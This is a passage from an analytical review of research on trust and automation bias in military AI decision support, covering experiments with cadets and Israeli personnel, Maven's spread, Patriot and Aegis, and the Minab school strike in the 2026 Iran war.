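In 2020, Konaev and her colleagues also recommended that the United States look for ways to cooperate with China and Russia on AI safety and maintain channels of communication for crises. They reasoned that fast, opaque systems could cause an escalation that no government wants. Good training in one army can't prevent an accident that starts with another army's machine. In their 2022 report, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Konaev and Nurkin shifted the emphasis, calling for norms among allies that would "contain and counter" Chinese and Russian models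 of technology. The AI company Accrete AI funded that report, which argued for faster adoption as well as for safety.

Konaev and her colleagues also asked researchers to distinguish near-term risks from long-term ones. In the near term, people may misuse systems that are already close to deployment. More advanced systems could bring greater dangers, but they face technical and organisational barriers and may never reach the field. For example, some observers feared that underwater drones would soon be able to find and follow nuclear-armed submarines. Konaev and her colleagues thought this was overstated, citing a 2019 RAND survey of 178 types of underwater drone and 89 types of surface drone, most of which were small or medium-sized and fairly slow. They wanted wargames and risk assessments to concentrate on near-term systems and the people who use them.

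The distinction helps in deciding what to work on first, but the boundary between the two changes over time. In 2020 they described AI for combat operations as a long-term objective. Less than six years later, US commands around the world were using it to help select targets.

### Where the Pentagon stands in 2026

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe how Maven Smart System, a decision support system used largely for targeting, spread through the US military. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences for it by early 2026.

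In the XVIII Airborne Corps, operators and software engineers developed the system together, which is close to the early user involvement that Konaev wanted. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want other units to adopt the corps's methods. They also ask the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to give commands teams to help with data and evaluation, which suggests that support for continuous testing hasn't kept up with the spread of the software. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave that office authority to remove barriers to data access. This should make the systems more useful, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tests them. Britain's written rules go further. According to *Principles into Practice*, the military rule JSP 936 requires continuous assessment throughout an AI system's life.

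Konaev's call for training on failures has led to more detailed proposals. A CSET report on decision support systems recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination and that units using the systems undergo regular certification. It also proposes that each unit have a responsible AI officer to record system flaws and user mistakes.

Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, found that the technology was "outrunning" the testing practices and training that troops need to trust it. He called for tests under battlefield conditions absent from a system's training, and for military education that would replace "reflexive doubt" with "earned confidence". He was judging the force as a whole, and some units will be better prepared than others. But his finding means that as of August 2026, nearly six years after Konaev and her colleagues asked for both,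 neither continuous testing nor training in how systems fail was standard across the US military.

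## Does the evidence gathered since 2021 support her?

Research since 2021 supports Konaev's view that trust depends on people and institutions as well as machines. It gives less support to the common fear that soldiers will simply obey AI. Israeli military personnel who tried a replica targeting system trusted it less than they trusted human analysts. American cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did, but the evidence doesn't show that their training was the reason.

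### What knowing about AI does

Konaev and her colleagues want armed forces to teach soldiers how AI systems fail, so it matters whether knowledge of AI improves the way people use its advice. Horowitz and Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

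In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience.

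People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. If the advice was wrong half the time, it contradicted half of all first answers, however accurate those answers were. In that case, people with a moderate background changed their answers in about half of their disagreements with the AI, and those with the most background did so in about a third.

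Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If they are right, a short introductory course could make soldiers rely on AI more than they should. But they compared people who already differed in background rather than teaching anyone. Their main measure also counts good and bad changes alike, so a lower figure needn't mean better calibration. Among people who had done badly in practice, though, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

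The experiment also supports Konaev's argument that engineering is not enough. People with below-average trust in AI responded little when they learned that the algorithm had been extensively tested. Those with above-average trust were much more willing to follow a tested algorithm than an untested one. A good test record may therefore do little to persuade operators who have low trust in AI.

### The West Point cadets

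In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier AI rounds in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
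| Easier AI rounds in which people did not switch after correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, whether it was a person or an algorithm, while the young civilians hardly did. This is close to what Konaev means by calibrated trust.

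Kahn and colleagues treat the 44 and 45 percent as algorithm aversion, and conclude that the cadets were just as reluctant as the public to take good advice. The figures probably overstate this reluctance. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the 516, and the researchers counted 229 as rejections. Since the cadets answered 77 percent of practice questions correctly, many had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm. The study is therefore much better evidence about overtrust than about undertrust.

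The comparison between cadets and civilians can't separate the effect of training from that of selection. West Point selects its cadets from people who want a military career, and they may have been more careful with advice before they arrived. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time doesn't invalidate the comparison, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved an effect of training.

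The researchers also found that, once they accounted for being at West Point, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether that person followed wrong advice, which is a further reason for caution. If the cadets' AI education explains their success, it must work through something the AI background score doesn't capture. A better study would test cadets when they arrive and again after training, or train a randomly chosen half of them first.

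The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but less likely to think it was more accurate than humans. The two groups had almost the same overall trust score (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1), so an army that measured trust with such a survey would have missed the large difference in their behaviour.

The experiment also gave the cadets little chance to become complacent. Konaev and colleagues worried about operators who stop checking a machine because it is nearly always right. In the experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time and the task lasted ten rounds. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The cadets might do worse after six months with a good system. The design couldn't test for errors of omission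 like those the pilots made in the flight simulator.

### Soldiers who preferred human analysts

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic setting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they built a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting. They then ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve simulated strikes. The researchers compared decisions based on intelligence from the AI system with those based on intelligence from human officers.

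In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. The difference was especially clear when they expected high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and civilian property). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

They also found that explanations helped. In the second experiment, participants saw three pieces of source data for each strike, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reprints the paper's abstract. According to the abstract, algorithm aversion fell, while Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. This supports Konaev's interest in explainable systems and is consistent with the robot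 experiments in which people could use an explanation before they acted.

The result seriously challenges the assumption that officers will approve AI recommendations without scrutiny. It challenges Konaev less, because she also warned about undertrust and called the evidence on dangerous situations contradictory. But preferring a human analyst is undertrust only if the AI is at least as reliable, and refusing a strike that might kill many civilians may be the right decision whoever recommended it.

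The comparison with human analysts also doesn't show how often people approve bad recommendations. If officers approved 70 percent of the mistaken strikes proposed by humans and 60 percent of those proposed by AI, they would show algorithm aversion but still approve most of the AI's mistakes. The stakes in the scenarios were high, but nobody was under fire or had a queue of targets waiting. Konaev and colleagues expected stress and competing tasks to increase reliance on machines, and a simulated decision can't reproduce much of either. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limits.

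Some accounts of the war in Gaza describe much less scrutiny. Fortune (2024) summarised claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched the characteristics of a militant. The officers said the list it produced held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and that they spent only seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. They also said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. If that meant one in ten people on the list was not a militant, 3,700 of the 37,000 were not.

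Fortune could not verify these accounts, and the Israeli military said it directed its strikes only at military targets and operatives. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted. Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they don't establish overtrust in Konaev's sense, since an officer can know a system's error rate and still follow orders to act on its output.

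### Two missile defence systems

Konaev and colleagues claim that organisations shape trust, and their main example is the Army's air defence culture before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the system that US Navy warships use against aircraft and missiles. Both systems are highly automated, can fire without a separate human order, and may leave their crews only seconds to decide.

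The Army and Navy used this automation differently. Army practice favoured Patriot's automatic mode, and crews trained largely through routine drills, which gave them little practice at questioning the system. The Navy expected the ship's commander to control the automation. Aegis crews set rules in advance for which threats the system may engage and how much human approval it needs, and their training covers managing those settings.

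This supports Konaev's claim, because similar technology did not produce the same habits in both services. But two cases can't show which difference between the services mattered. A warship's commander is on board with a large crew, while a Patriot battery may depend on a few junior soldiers and a distant command post. The systems also face different threats, in airspace with different amounts of friendly traffic. The comparison isn't independent of the other American evidence, since Kahn also co-wrote both aircraft identification studies.

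Keeping people in control did not always prevent disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. The Patriot and Vincennes cases illustrate Konaev's view that trusting a system too much or too little can kill.

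### The war with Iran and the Minab school

The United States used AI-supported targeting on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In an article published by Georgia Tech (2026), a former Navy intelligence officer cites a Washington Post report that AI helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The military combined Maven with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to identify targets and decide which to attack first.

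A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the pace alone doesn't show that people failed to check them. If each target needed ten minutes of review, 1,000 would take about 167 hours of work, which seven people working around the clock could do in a day. Whether the checks were adequate depends on how many people did them, what information they had, and whether they could stop a strike.

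One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. All three explanations can be true, but they have different implications for Konaev's argument.

If the intelligence was out of date, the software may have processed it correctly and still pointed to the wrong place. An operator would have needed to know the age of the data as well as the quality of the software. If people ignored warnings, somebody had already noticed a problem, and the failure lay with whoever should have acted on it. Over-reliance on AI is the explanation closest to Konaev's overtrust. To establish it, investigators would have to show that people skipped a check or dismissed contrary evidence because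 they trusted the system, and not because they were rushed or following orders.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Even if the company is right, people may have relied on the software for something it could not do, such as noticing that a building's use had changed. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so Minab is a reason to investigate whether overtrust caused the deaths, but not yet evidence that it did.

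### The triage trap

All of these experiments asked people to judge cases they were given. Software like Maven also helps decide which cases a commander sees. Critics of AI decision support warn of a "triage trap", in which the commander may judge every visible option well, but the software has already made the most important choice by leaving other options out. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing sensing, targeting and parts of judgement "deeper into the system".

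Suppose a system examines 1,000 possible targets and shows a commander the 40 it ranks highest. The commander knows that about 4 of the 40 will be wrong and checks them carefully. The commander's trust in the recommendations is calibrated, but it provides no information about the other 960, which may include an urgent threat. The software may also have left out a recent photograph that would have changed the commander's mind about one of the 40.

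Konaev's definition of trust can accommodate part of this objection. Choosing what to display is one of the system's tasks, so a person can have too much or too little confidence in the system's ability to do it. However, it is difficult to learn how much confidence is right. Konaev and colleagues expect trust to develop through repeated interaction, but an operator who never sees the discarded options gets no feedback about them. Warning operators about automation bias won't help much either, since they have no contrary evidence to look at.

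Her attention to the rest of the team and its institutions leads to a better answer. Testers can examine the whole list, even if the commander can't, and the traceable records she and her colleagues ask for could show why the software dropped an option. A unit could also have analysts review a random sample of what the system leaves out. This would take a lot of work. If 10 of the 960 discarded targets were important, a sample of 50 would have only about a 40 percent chance of including even one of them. Konaev and her colleagues call for continued testing and monitoring but don't explain how to apply them to options that nobody sees.

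Shereshevsky raises a related problem that better filtering would not solve. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number of targets. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if every recommendation were accurate and every officer's trust well calibrated, the destruction could be far greater than before.

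Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany consider stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that use such systems, or a rule allowing those strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that the rules could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.
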